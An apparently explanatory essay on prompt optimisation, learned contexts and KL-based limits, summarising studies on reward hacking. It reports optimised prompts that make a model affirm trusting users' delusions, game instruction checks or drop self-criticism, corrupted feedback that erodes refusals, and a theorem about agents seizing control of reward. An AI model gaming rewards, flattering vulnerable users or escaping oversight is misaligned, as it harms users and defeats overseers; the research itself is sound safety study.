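Reinforcement learning used 24,000 rollouts on each task, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GEPA's largest gains were on the two document tasks, where the seed prompts left out most of the strategy. Reinforcement learning did clearly better than GEPA on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems. A competition problem already contains everything the solver needs, so an instruction may have less to add.

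Training sometimes improves accuracy more than prompt optimisation does. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on the same model with a harder version of HoVer and with CodeIO, which asks what a program will output. The optimised prompt raised accuracy from 2.6% to 10.1% on HoVer and from 22.8% to 30.2% on CodeIO. Reinforcement learning reached 19.7% on HoVer and 41.4% on CodeIO.

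GEPA's prompts also transferred between models. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. Its aggregate score rose by 9.00 points, from 53.03 to 62.03, with about half of the gain coming from HotpotQA. Optimising on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised the score by 12.19 points. The prompts therefore seem to contain mostly information about the tasks and to depend little on the model they were optimised on. A search on a small, cheap model can also change the usual behaviour of a larger one that was not used in the search.

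Some gains reflect very little change in what the model does. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With the original prompt, the model correctly answered 91, but the scoring program marked it wrong because it took the last number in the response, 10, as the answer. The optimised prompt included an instruction to put the final answer prominently at the end, and the program then marked the same answer correct. The search had adapted the prompt to a quirk of the scoring program. It could equally adapt a prompt to a loophole, as *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examines with GEPA.

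### Writing code for an unfamiliar chip

Agrawal and colleagues' experiment on kernels is more relevant to anchoring. A kernel is a small program written to run fast on a particular chip, here an AMD neural processing unit with a recently introduced design. The score was vector utilisation, which is how fully a program uses the parts of the chip that process many numbers at once. GPT-4o wrote each kernel, was given the compiler errors and speed measurements, and tried again up to ten times, with only its best attempt counted.

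| Set-up | Mean vector utilisation |
|---|---|
| Up to ten refinements | 4.25% |
| The same, with passages retrieved from technical manuals | 16.33% |
| The same, with retrieval and MIPROv2 | 19.03% |
| Up to ten refinements with a single GEPA prompt and no retrieval | 26.85% |
| The full GEPA search, without retrieval in the refinement loop | 30.52% |

The full search reached the highest figure, but it also made many more attempts. The comparison between 4.25% and 26.85% better isolates the effect of the prompt, because the model, the number of refinements and the rule for choosing among them were the same. The first prompt gave poor kernels even when the best of up to ten attempts was picked, while the second usually gave much better ones.

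This is close to the earlier example of contexts A and B, in which changing the context had a much larger effect than selection. But it isn't a measured amplification factor, because mean utilisation is not a probability and nobody sampled thousands of kernels under the first prompt to see how often a good one appeared. The ten attempts also weren't independent, since each one depended on the errors in the previous one.

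The search ran on the same kernel tasks that supplied the final scores, so the prompt could fit those tasks closely. Agrawal and colleagues intended this, since they were testing GEPA as a way to solve a fixed list of problems. When a kernel failed, the feedback function looked up relevant passages in the technical manuals and passed them to the model that rewrote the prompt. The finished prompt therefore included knowledge of the hardware that GPT-4o may never have learned. Retrieval alone had raised utilisation to 16.33%, about half of the rise to 26.85%, which gives a rough idea of how much the manuals contributed. The rest presumably came from selecting and organising their contents.

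Written feedback also helps when every attempt fails. Pass-or-fail scores then give a search almost no information, but an error message can still show where an attempt went wrong. Tiwari and colleagues demonstrated this with a puzzle that involved finding a path between two points in a network, which their model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning on scores alone made hardly any progress for about 250 training steps. When they combined it with GEPA, which could use feedback on where each proposed path failed, rewards began to appear at around step 50.

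Sometimes the imported information is a single fact. *P^2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. Without help, the model put three spheres on a plane and one on top, and answered 1 + √2. GEPA then produced a template for hard mathematics problems that suggested placing objects at the corners of regular solids, and gave the ratio √(3/8) for the distance from a tetrahedron's centre to its corners. With the template, the model found the right answer, 1 + √6/2. The model probably knew what a tetrahedron was, so the template seems to have supplied a hint about which knowledge to use and a constant the model would otherwise have had to derive.

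### Trivia that ruins a mathematics test

Agrawal and colleagues also rewarded GEPA for finding prompts that lowered the score. The prompts could not contradict the task and had to keep all the information needed to do it. They ran the search on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested on AIME-2025, with five attempts at each of its 30 problems.

The original prompt for GPT-5 Mini contained instructions to answer the question and end with the final answer in a set format. The searched prompt kept these instructions and added trivia: honey never spoils, the Nile is over 6,650 kilometres long, and dolphins sleep with one eye open. The score fell from 76% to 10%.

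When Agrawal and colleagues read GPT-5 Mini's responses, they found that most ended with the placeholder text from the format instruction instead of an answer, so the model may still have been able to do the mathematics. They attribute this to the combination of irrelevant details and a strict format. The search had also reworded the format instruction, which made it easier to take literally, so the irrelevant details may not be the only cause.

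The failure is harmless, but it shows how easily a context can change a model's typical behaviour. The prompt contains no instruction to give a placeholder or a wrong answer, and a person checking it for malicious content would probably find it only a little odd. The failure also appeared on problems that the search had not used. The search did not need access to the model's weights or gradients, since GEPA works from text and scores.

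The size of the change is harder to determine. Since 76% of the responses to the original prompt were correct, at most 24% could have ended in a placeholder. If "most" means more than half, the new prompt made that ending at least twice as likely. The true factor is probably much larger, because a model that gets three quarters of these problems right is unlikely to make such an error often. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

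An adversary could also have produced GPT-5 Mini's drop from 76% to about 10% by selecting among its answers. If the model had a 76% chance of solving each problem, drawing eight answers per problem and keeping a wrong one whenever there was one would lower its score to about 11%. Real problems vary in difficulty, and those the model almost always solves would take many more draws. Still, the drop is better evidence that typical behaviour is fragile than that the context did something selection could not.

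### How far do the outputs move?

A change in score gives only a lower limit on the change in the distribution. Sorting outputs into right and wrong throws information away, so the KL divergence between the two full distributions is at least the divergence between the two success rates. For the trivia prompt, that minimum is

0.10 · ln(0.10/0.76) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.24) ≈ 0.99 nats.

GEPA's 20-point gain on HotpotQA implies a divergence of at least 0.08 nats between outputs under the old and new prompts. Best-of-100 sampling can shift a distribution by up to 3.6 nats, so the gain alone doesn't prove that the new prompt moved the outputs further than ordinary selection could. The actual divergence may be far larger, because it includes changes that the score doesn't measure and accumulates over the length of a response. An average shift of 0.001 nats per token comes to 3.6 nats over 3,600 tokens.

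Researchers can measure a prompt's effect more directly by fixing a response and comparing its probability under two prompts. The difference between the two log probabilities is the logarithm of the context's amplification factor for that response. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) made this comparison for 552 open models, using prompts edited by adding "Let's think step by step" or by repeating the whole prompt.

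The two edits had roughly additive effects on average log probability. Across models, the sum of their separate changes had a correlation of 0.987 with the change from making both edits at once. Adding logarithms means multiplying amplification factors, so the effects of an optimiser's many edits would compound if the same pattern held, but that is a large extrapolation from two edits that nobody had optimised. Oyama and colleagues also tried to predict changes in test scores from the shifts in probability. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.73, so the two measures are related but not interchangeable.

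Lu and colleagues come closest to a measurement for searched prompts. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, used GEPA to write templates for the problems the models kept failing, and then trained the models to solve those problems without the templates. Partway through training, they tested the models on 1,980 hard problems, with six attempts at each problem using a template and six without. On 559 of these problems, all six attempts without a template failed, while attempts with a template succeeded 14% of the time on average.

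The rise from 0% to 14% suggests that templates can make a very rare success fairly common, but part of it is probably chance. Lu and colleagues chose these problems because all six attempts had failed, and a model that solves a problem 10% or 20% of the time can easily fail six times in a row. Fresh attempts without a template would probably have solved some of them too. Over all 1,980 problems, the success rate rose only from 47.7% to 53.0%.

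For each token in a response written with a template, Lu and colleagues divided its probability without the template by its probability with it. They left a token out of training if this ratio was below 0.01 or above 10. A ratio below 0.01 means that the template made the token over 100 times more likely. When they kept such tokens in, one training run went well for most of its length and then collapsed, which they attribute to rare but extreme ratios. Leaving them out helped the larger of two models in all four comparisons and had mixed effects on the smaller one. So a readable template can sometimes greatly change the probability of single tokens, although these ratios don't measure how much it changes the probability of a whole response or a kind of behaviour.

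Prompts that score better may also shift a model's outputs further from what it would write unaided. Using the best template written by a stronger outside model, the model solved 31.7% of a held-out set of hard problems, compared with 26.7% using the best template written by its own starting version. But training on the results of the stronger model's templates produced a worse final model, which averaged 57.9% on six tests against 64.2%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's templates drew out reasoning that was harder to learn because it was further from what the model would write unaided. They did not measure that distance.

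Some published KL figures don't measure how much an optimised prompt changes behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues alternate between optimising prompts and training weights, and report up to 70% less KL divergence from the base model than with reinforcement learning alone, for the same reward. Their figure compares the new weights with the old ones, so it leaves out the effect of replacing the original prompt with an optimised one. If GEPA ran alone, the weights would not change and this divergence would be zero, however differently the system behaved.

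### Learned context in place of new weights

Tiwari and colleagues describe the weights and the optimised prompt as two places where a system stores what it has learned. They call the weights "slow" and the prompt "fast" because the prompt is much quicker to change. On the harder version of HoVer, their system solved 11.6% of problems with trained weights alone, 10.6% with the optimised prompt alone, and 21.2% with both. A growing number of methods store everything they learn in the context, without changing the weights.

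*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, adapts GRPO to improve a model's answers by changing its context instead of training it. The model answers each question five times. When some answers succeed and others fail, it compares them and writes a short lesson, which it adds to a library or uses to revise an earlier lesson. The library is then included in the context for later questions. The team calls it a "token prior", meaning text that shifts the model's probabilities much as training would. With 100 practice problems and about $18 of computing, the method raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus's score on AIME-2025 from 67.9% to 73.3% when the model could run code.

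Most of this gain depended on outside information. When the model wrote the same number of lessons without working through any problems, it scored 67.3%, slightly below where it started. It reached 68.9% when it practised without seeing the correct answers, and 73.3% when it could see them. The correct answers to 100 problems contain little information compared with a technical manual, but they let the model identify which of its own attempts to learn from.

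The Youtu-Agent team also argues that the frozen model gives the method a built-in stability, comparable to the KL constraint in GRPO. Frozen weights do make the change reversible, since deleting the library fully restores the original behaviour, whereas a change to the weights can affect every later use of the model. But a KL constraint directly penalises the distance between two distributions, and frozen weights impose no such penalty when the context changes. GPT-5 Mini's weights were also frozen when some trivia in its context cut its score from 76% to 10%. Any stability the method has must come from the kind of lessons in the library, which in these experiments were advice about solving problems.

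The contexts are also getting longer. Agrawal and colleagues count brevity as an advantage of GEPA, whose prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that short prompts leave out details that matter in specialised work. Their method, ACE, builds a "playbook". One part of the system attempts tasks, another draws lessons from the results, and a third adds them as separate entries, each with a count of how often it helped or harmed. Average scores were 10.6% higher than those of strong alternatives on agent tasks and 8.6% higher on financial ones. ACE can also extend the playbook during use, so an agent's later contexts include what it learned from earlier tasks.

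ACE adds entries to the context one at a time because rewriting the whole context can erase most of what the system has learned and lower its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tracked an earlier method that had the model rewrite all of its context at every step. At step 60, the context was 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the context to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1% with no change to the weights. The model had scored 63.7% with no learned context.

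*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a successor to ACE, reports learned contexts of between 1,500 and 86,000 tokens. At 3 bits a token, the longest would carry about 258,000 bits, so the limits on what a short prompt can specify hardly matter at that length. A context of 86,000 tokens is roughly as long as a novel, and few people would check one closely after every update, although Zhang and colleagues claim readability as one advantage of learned contexts over new weights.

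Longer contexts also leave more room for details that apply to only one task. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA in two phases on tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and to 195 after the second, and the new text consisted of named lessons from particular tasks. Some of it appeared to be specific to the first set of tasks, and performance on later tasks suffered. GEPA's checks should filter out lessons that help on only one example, but a prompt can pass if it also contains enough useful advice. The useless lines then stay in the context of every later request.

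Developers can easily use these methods in products. GEPA and MIPROv2 are both available in DSPy, and Meta publishes llama-prompt-ops, an open-source tool that optimises prompts and helps developers switch from other companies' models to its Llama models. The availability of these tools doesn't show how many products use optimised prompts. But developers have an ordinary reason to run a new search whenever they change models, because a prompt that suits one set of weights may not suit another. When Tiwari and colleagues gave their trained model a prompt optimised for the base model, its accuracy fell from 21.2% to 17.9%. Each new search replaces the context, so any rate of unwanted behaviour measured under the old prompt no longer describes the system in use.

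## Does optimising a prompt for reward produce instructions to cheat?

When a reward function rewards cheating, a prompt optimiser can write instructions to cheat, usually in plain English. How often this happens depends on how easy the loophole is to find and whether anyone has asked the optimiser to look for one.

The main evidence comes from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, by Caleb Biddulph and Micah Carroll. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards and compared reinforcement learning with GEPA, a method in which a language model revises a prompt after reading records of earlier attempts. Both methods started from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 wrote GEPA's new prompts.

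Each response had two scores between 0 and 1. The proxy reward is the flawed score that the search or the training optimises. The true reward, which neither method uses, represents what a developer would want. A response counts as reward hacking if it raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

### Three rewards that pay for cheating

Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice exam questions. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a black square beside one option or a snippet of grading code that gives an answer letter. A model gets the proxy reward for choosing the hinted answer on these questions and the right answer on the others.

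In Targeted Sycophancy, a simulated user asks the model about a delusional idea. The model also sees summaries of that user's earlier conversations, one of which shows whether the user follows AI advice blindly or checks it. The proxy reward is higher for agreeing with trusting users, but for sceptical users it is higher for replies that show empathy, offer a realistic explanation and suggest talking to someone.

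In Word Chain, the model must link two words through common phrases. STEP can lead to GAME, for example, because both appear in "step up your game". The model must then list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. A second model reads the whole response, including this criticism, before grading the links, so honest self-criticism can lower the score.

A model can carry out all three hacks without step-by-step reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks of this kind because they expected prompts to reveal more about them than a trained model's reasoning would. They don't expect this advantage for complex exploits, such as those in coding tasks, which a model usually has to reason about.

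### A prompt that sorts users by trust

One optimised prompt for Targeted Sycophancy is about 3,500 characters long. It begins with an instruction to maximise reward by working out from the user's history how much they trust AI. It then gives two ways to reply, paraphrased here.

| | Users who act on AI advice without checking | Users who check AI advice or consult experts |
|---|---|---|
| Position to take | The user's intuition is correct | No credible evidence supports the idea |
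| Opening | "Absolutely" or "Yes" | Sympathy for how the user feels |
| Explanation | Quantum physics, parapsychology or systems theory, depending on the topic | Stress, or the mind's tendency to see patterns |
| Further rule | Never doubt the belief or explain it psychologically | Warn that the belief can do harm, and recommend a doctor, therapist or other professional |

With this prompt, the model agreed with the delusional ideas of 92% of trusting users in the test set. The proxy reward was 0.83 and the true reward was 0.46.

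Suppose a teacher who lets the assistant grade papers without checking its grading asks whether the new streetlights are watching her. The prompt instructs the assistant to answer with a confident yes and scientific-sounding support, whereas a user who checks facts online would get a sympathetic no. Someone who tested the system only with sceptical users would see nothing wrong, but anyone who read the prompt would find the rule in its opening lines.

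### Is the hack easier to find in a prompt or in a model's reasoning?

Developers often look for reward hacking by reading a trained model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. To compare this with reading an optimised prompt, Biddulph and Carroll took responses that contained the hack and had GPT-5 judge whether the prompt, or the trained model's reasoning, expressed an intention to use it. Two human annotators checked a sample of the AI judges' decisions. They agreed with the judges on 88% of them and with each other on 93%.

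Among models that hacked often, the hack appeared more consistently in the prompts than in the reasoning in all three tasks. The gap was largest in Word Chain, where the judge found the hack in the prompt for 93% of hacked responses when the optimiser was told to look for hacks, and for 32% when it wasn't. The judge found it in the trained models' reasoning for only 1%. The 32% figure is rough because it comes from a single run.

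In Targeted Sycophancy, GPT-5 judged that the reasoning of the models that hacked most revealed the hack 45% of the time. When Claude Opus 5 judged a sample, the estimate rose to about 75%, so the advantage of prompts over reasoning may be much smaller there. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the samples of reasoning but only 4% of the prompts. Reasoning is harder to judge because it often describes a hack without giving the motive, whereas an optimised prompt usually contains a direct instruction. In its reasoning, for instance, a model may note that the user believes the answer is A, look for reasons to support A, and then choose it.

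These comparisons cover cases in which the search had already found a hack, and ordinary GEPA often found none. It easily found the hints in the exam questions, but in each of the other two tasks only one of nine runs produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60%. The models writing the prompts seemed to avoid suggesting hacks, which Biddulph and Carroll attribute to safety training. They therefore added a paragraph to the optimiser's own instructions that asked for any strategies that raised the reward and said the test was only a simulation.

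That reluctance is a form of anchoring in the model that writes the prompts. GEPA samples its candidate prompts from a language model, and a well-behaved model seldom writes instructions to deceive people. Adding a single paragraph to the optimiser's context made such instructions much more common. A developer who relies on the optimiser to behave well is therefore also relying on what its context contains.

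Instructions to cheat don't always work. In one version of the exam task, the hint was a wrong answer the assistant had given earlier, and the user told the model not to anchor on its previous response. The model didn't reliably obey the optimised prompt's conflicting instruction to repeat that response. When the researchers deleted the user's instruction, the average reward under one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

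### Removing the offending lines

A developer can edit a prompt directly, which isn't possible with a strategy stored in a model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll described each hack to Gemini 3 Pro and had it delete the parts of the prompt that encouraged the hack while keeping the rest. This step, which they call sanitising, reduced hacking and raised the true reward, but lowered the proxy reward somewhat.

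In one prompt for Targeted Sycophancy, sanitising removed the test of trust and the instructions to agree, so every user got the reply meant for sceptics. This raised the true reward, although Biddulph and Carroll point out that a real assistant shouldn't send everyone to talk to a human. Sanitising one prompt for the exam questions left only an instruction about the format of the answer. So some of the legitimate advice these searches find is quite modest.

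The published Word Chain averages let us calculate how the quality of the chains changed. The true reward is the average of two scores, one for the quality of the chain, graded without the model's commentary, and one for whether the response contains genuine self-criticism. A response counts as hacking when that criticism is missing, so the hacking rate gives the share of responses with genuine criticism. Average chain quality is twice the average true reward minus that share.

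| Prompt | Hacking rate | True reward | Implied chain quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 47.0% | 0.392 | 0.25 |
| Sanitised with a description of the hack | 24.7% | 0.492 | 0.23 |
| Sanitised with a general definition of hacking | 43.4% | 0.412 | 0.26 |

Sanitising with a description of the hack nearly halved the hacking rate and left the chains about as good as before. The gain in true reward came from the restored self-criticism.

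The general definition had little effect in Word Chain, but it worked about as well as the specific one in the other two tasks. The sanitising model lacked the information that every user asks for criticism, so it did not identify an instruction to leave criticism out as a problem. A human reviewer would need the same information.

Another questionable strategy survived the specific version. The task asks for set phrases such as "fast food", whose meaning doesn't follow entirely from the separate words. One optimised prompt included advice to join words through "the", "a" or "to", and described such pairs as "acceptable and high-scoring". It gave the example AIRCRAFT → THE → COMPLETION, based on "the aircraft" and "the completion". This looks like a second way to exploit a lenient grader. The sanitising model left it in because its instructions covered only missing self-criticism. The true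 reward might not expose it either, since it relies on the same grader to score the chains. A person reading the prompt can spot it, but only if they look for more than the hack they already know about.

### Hacks that no line describes

In some cases sanitising reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, because phrases that encouraged hacking remained. One prompt described the model as a logic engine built to interact with a grading script, and this description alone made the model copy the answer from the grading code more often. Another prompt recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the model to support delusions with pseudoscience.

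GEPA also produced an indirect prompt without any editing. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the prompt banned weak links and required chains of exactly three words. When no strong chain of that length existed, the model typically used a weak link and didn't mention it. Neither instruction tells the model to hide anything. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice that such instructions look odd or unnecessary. That is plausible for a one-page prompt but less so for the novel-length contexts that some newer methods build.

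Long prompts are harder to review even when every line is harmless, because a reader can't tell which instructions matter. The researchers therefore had a model repeatedly remove segments and test the shortened prompt. This could cut more than half of a prompt's length while keeping at least 95% of its reward, and the hack remained just as visible.

A prompt may also omit a hack that the model commits without encouragement. In the earlier version of Word Chain, users asked for a critical assessment but didn't explicitly ask for a list of flaws. The model rarely criticised itself under any system prompt, so the search didn't need to add an instruction against self-criticism. Someone reading an optimised prompt may therefore see how the search changed the model's behaviour but miss bad behaviour that was already typical.

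### Learning from a trained model

Reinforcement learning reached a higher reward than any prompt in two of the three tasks, but it needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model. If a prompt search misses a hack that raises the reward, someone reading the prompts it produces can't learn of the hack from them.

To help the search, Biddulph and Carroll first trained a teacher model with reinforcement learning. They showed the optimiser the teacher's response and score on each example, and asked it for instructions that would make the untrained model behave the same way. In Word Chain, this raised the average final reward by 0.18. It made no statistically significant difference in the other two tasks, but one of those comparisons involved only 18 runs. Also showing the optimiser the teacher's reasoning did not significantly improve results, and may have worsened them in Word Chain.

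This could help developers understand a model they have already trained, by turning some of what it learned into text that people can judge. Imitative generalization, an older proposal, has a similar aim. But the optimised prompt is only a hypothesis about what the teacher learned. It may reach a similar score with a different strategy, and it won't show any strategy in the teacher's weights that doesn't fit into a prompt.

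### Gaming ordinary instructions

An optimiser can also game a score that nobody designed to be exploitable. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses the term "prompt hacking" for optimised prompts that game the evaluation criteria in undesirable ways. In one case, when a user asked for at least 50 sentences, the optimiser changed this to exactly 65. In others, it lowered a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the user had never objected to.

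The experiment used 148 requests from an instruction-following test, all of which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each optimiser rewrote every request so that GPT-4o would satisfy the automatic checks more reliably. GPT-4.1 judged three times whether each rewritten prompt gamed the criteria, and the majority verdict was used. TextGrad revises a prompt repeatedly in response to written criticism. PrefPO compares the outputs of two prompts and revises the prompt that did worse, and PrefPO-Minimal also asks for the smallest possible change.

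| Prompts | Judged to be prompt hacking | Passed all 20 test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 12.8% | n/a |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% |

The judge flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimiser had touched, so the rates are probably too high. No human checked the verdicts, and the researchers were testing their own method. TextGrad's prompts were on average nearly 15 times as long as the originals, which gave the judge more text to flag. Still, TextGrad's rate was more than twice PrefPO's, though the two had similar success on the test, which suggests that much of the gaming was unnecessary for a high score.

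Most of these changes are far milder than encouraging a delusion. A limit of 200 words just leaves a margin for error when the user wants fewer than 300. But the automatic checks don't measure what the user loses. For a request for a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, TextGrad produced a 4,002-character prompt that banned apostrophes, quotation marks and contractions. PrefPO's prompt for the same poem was 350 characters long and also passed every time, so TextGrad had made an odd kind of poem typical without improving the score.

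### When the feedback is wrong

A prompt search optimises for the feedback it receives, whether or not that feedback reflects what the developer wants. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, found that corrupted feedback can steer an optimiser towards prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests, even though the optimiser's stated goal is still to make the model more helpful. An attacker who can influence the feedback can therefore cause this without access to the model's weights.

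Honest feedback can have a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues optimised prompts on harmful requests, the model became slightly safer with an ordinary helpfulness score but less safe with a score for correctness. They suggest that the helpfulness score had also been rewarding caution. A developer could therefore weaken a model's refusals by choosing a different measure of quality. The size of the effect in normal use is uncertain, because every request in the search was harmful and the researchers reported the worst prompt found at any step, which a developer might never deploy.

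### Does readable text make up for the lost anchor?

In one sense, anchoring gave no protection in these experiments. The model's weights never changed, but an ordinary sample under the optimised sycophancy prompt was usually a hack, so drawing only one response would not have helped.

But the experiments don't show that the search made an extremely rare behaviour common. The untrained model already hacked some of the time in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy. In Word Chain, about a quarter of responses still lacked genuine self-criticism after sanitising. If every response had that chance of hacking, and the scorer always ranked uncritical answers higher, best-of-nine sampling would return a hack 92% of the time, which matches the hacking rate of the highest-scoring Word Chain prompt. The anchoring argument gives little reassurance when the unwanted behaviour is already this common, so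 the results are better evidence about flawed rewards than about how far a search can move a model from its typical behaviour.

The argument for prompt optimisation is that people can read and edit what the search has learned. They can't do that with reinforcement learning, which also wasn't anchored in these experiments because the training used no KL penalty. Prompts are readable when the search has a language model write instructions in English, but a search over individual tokens can produce prompts that nobody can interpret.

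It may also depend on there being no penalty for plainly describing the hack, as was the case in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments. Even so, in the earlier version of Word Chain, GEPA sometimes produced conflicting rules that led the model to pass over its weak links without being told to. A developer who rejected every prompt that openly described a hack, then kept optimising for the same flawed reward, might select for indirect prompts like these. Sanitising the prompt once, after the search, creates less pressure towards indirect prompts. The edited prompt is still a new context, so the developer has to measure the hacking rate again with it.

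## What happens when an agent's own actions build the context?

An agent's outputs become part of its next context, so a little selection at each step can add up to a very large change over a whole run. The context can also drift without deliberate search, because the notes an agent writes for itself affect how it handles later tasks.

### Selection over rounds

Suppose that a model draws n continuations in each round, a scorer picks one, and the chosen continuation joins the context. Let p(y₁, …, yₖ) be the probability that the model would take a particular series of k steps without selection. The best-of-n bound allows a factor of n in each round, and multiplying over the rounds gives

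P(the loop takes steps y₁, …, yₖ) ≤ nᵏ · p(y₁, …, yₖ).

With n × k draws, the loop can give a factor of up to nᵏ, whereas picking the best of N complete runs gives a factor of at most N. The N · n limit for randomly drawn contexts doesn't apply, because the loop selects its contexts.

Suppose a task has 20 rounds, and in each round the model has a 1-in-10 chance of taking a particular step. Without selection, it takes all 20 steps with probability 10⁻²⁰. With 50 draws per round and a scorer that always recognises the right step, the chance of success in one round is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995. The chance of success in all 20 rounds is then about 0.90.

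| Procedure | Steps generated | Chance of all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One run without selection | 20 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Best of 1,000 complete runs | 20,000 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Best of 50 in each of 20 rounds | 1,000 | about 0.90 |

KL divergence adds up over the rounds. Best-of-50 selection can add as much as 2.9 nats per round, or 59 nats over 20 rounds, compared with 5.9 nats for a single best-of-1,000 selection.

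This is an idealised case. If the scorer could judge only the finished run, the first 19 choices would be made without feedback and the chance of success would be about 10⁻¹⁹. Success also depends on the rarity being spread over many steps. If one step has a probability of one in a billion, 50 draws will almost never include it, however easy the other steps are. A loop is therefore most powerful when each step in the right direction raises the score a little.

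### A new situation and a simple plan

The example assumes that the right step stays equally rare in every round. In practice, earlier steps can change the probabilities the model assigns to later ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that a base model may give little protection once an agent's history contains something new.

One paper analyses an agent that maximises a reward while staying close, in KL divergence, to an imitator, a model that has observed trusted people and predicts what they would do next. The imitator can't be sure that they would never take a particular action. Suppose the people would never press a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1%. An agent that matches the imitator, and so presses the button 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the people.

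For the main theorem, the imitator is an idealised learner that uses Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives each a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits. The theorem uses these terms:

- K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, so simple things have a small K.
- E is an event that has just happened for the first time in the agent's history.
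- U is the utility function, which scores whole histories. For a reward-seeking agent, it may simply add up the rewards.
- ξ is the imitator, and ξ(x) is the probability it gave to the history x so far.
- v is any target below the highest expected utility that the agent could achieve from this point.

Theorem 1 states that some policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, has an expected utility above v and also satisfies, in bits,

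KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(x)).

The constant d is the length of some general-purpose code. The last term specifies the threshold at which a search accepts a policy as good enough, and v can be adjusted slightly to make that threshold a simple number. The right-hand side does not depend on how safely the people behaved or on how many more actions the agent will take.

The proof has four steps. Call the right-hand side Δ.

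1. For any hypothesis about the people, construct a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens. After E, the twin predicts that they will follow a policy with a utility above v.
2. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2⁻ᐞ times the original's, where the exponent is minus Δ.
3. Before E, the two hypotheses have made identical predictions. No evidence so far can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights hasn't changed.
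4. The weights of all hypotheses add up to 1, so the twins together have a weight of at least 2 to the power of minus Δ. After E, the imitator therefore gives every course of action at least that fraction of the probability that the high-utility policy gives it. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at most Δ bits.

The twins resemble the difficult case in the two-source model, where a bad source writes exactly like the good one until a rare situation arises. Here the rare situation is E, and an optimiser can exploit whatever weight the twins still have.

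The agent can save its KL allowance by copying the imitator until E, something new and simple, happens, and then switch. Switching uses a limited amount of the allowance once, however many actions the agent takes afterwards. Cohen and colleagues are most worried about cases where the agent can keep the reward near its maximum only by taking control of it from people.

Proposition 2 shows that more training data does very little to reduce new events. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching step T is always new when it happens, and some enormous values of T, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions.

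The theorem doesn't establish that a small KL allowance is unsafe. Cohen and colleagues call d small because it covers only the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, but that code would take hundreds of bits or more in an ordinary programming language. An allowance of 20 nats is only 29 bits. Also, no one can run Solomonoff induction, and a trained network may not keep anything like these twins. The more robust point is that a good imitator has to give some probability to a range of actions in new situations, and an optimiser can exploit this.

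### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar weakness in Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that had not been further trained as an assistant. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and an agent wrote the teacher's. A separate model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

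The agent started from Mixtral's predictions for the teacher and learned to adjust them through reinforcement learning. Its design limited the total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. This limit is stricter than the usual KL penalty, which an agent can outweigh with enough reward.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing as well, and the rating model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so the agent could fit many of these moderate rewards into one conversation. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more.

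Most of the KL divergence came from the first few responses. After several silent exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. The agent's early actions had created a context that made an odd way to teach typical. A limit of 10 nats was too small for the agent to make the change in spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used almost all 10 to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

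GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had undergone less optimisation:

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

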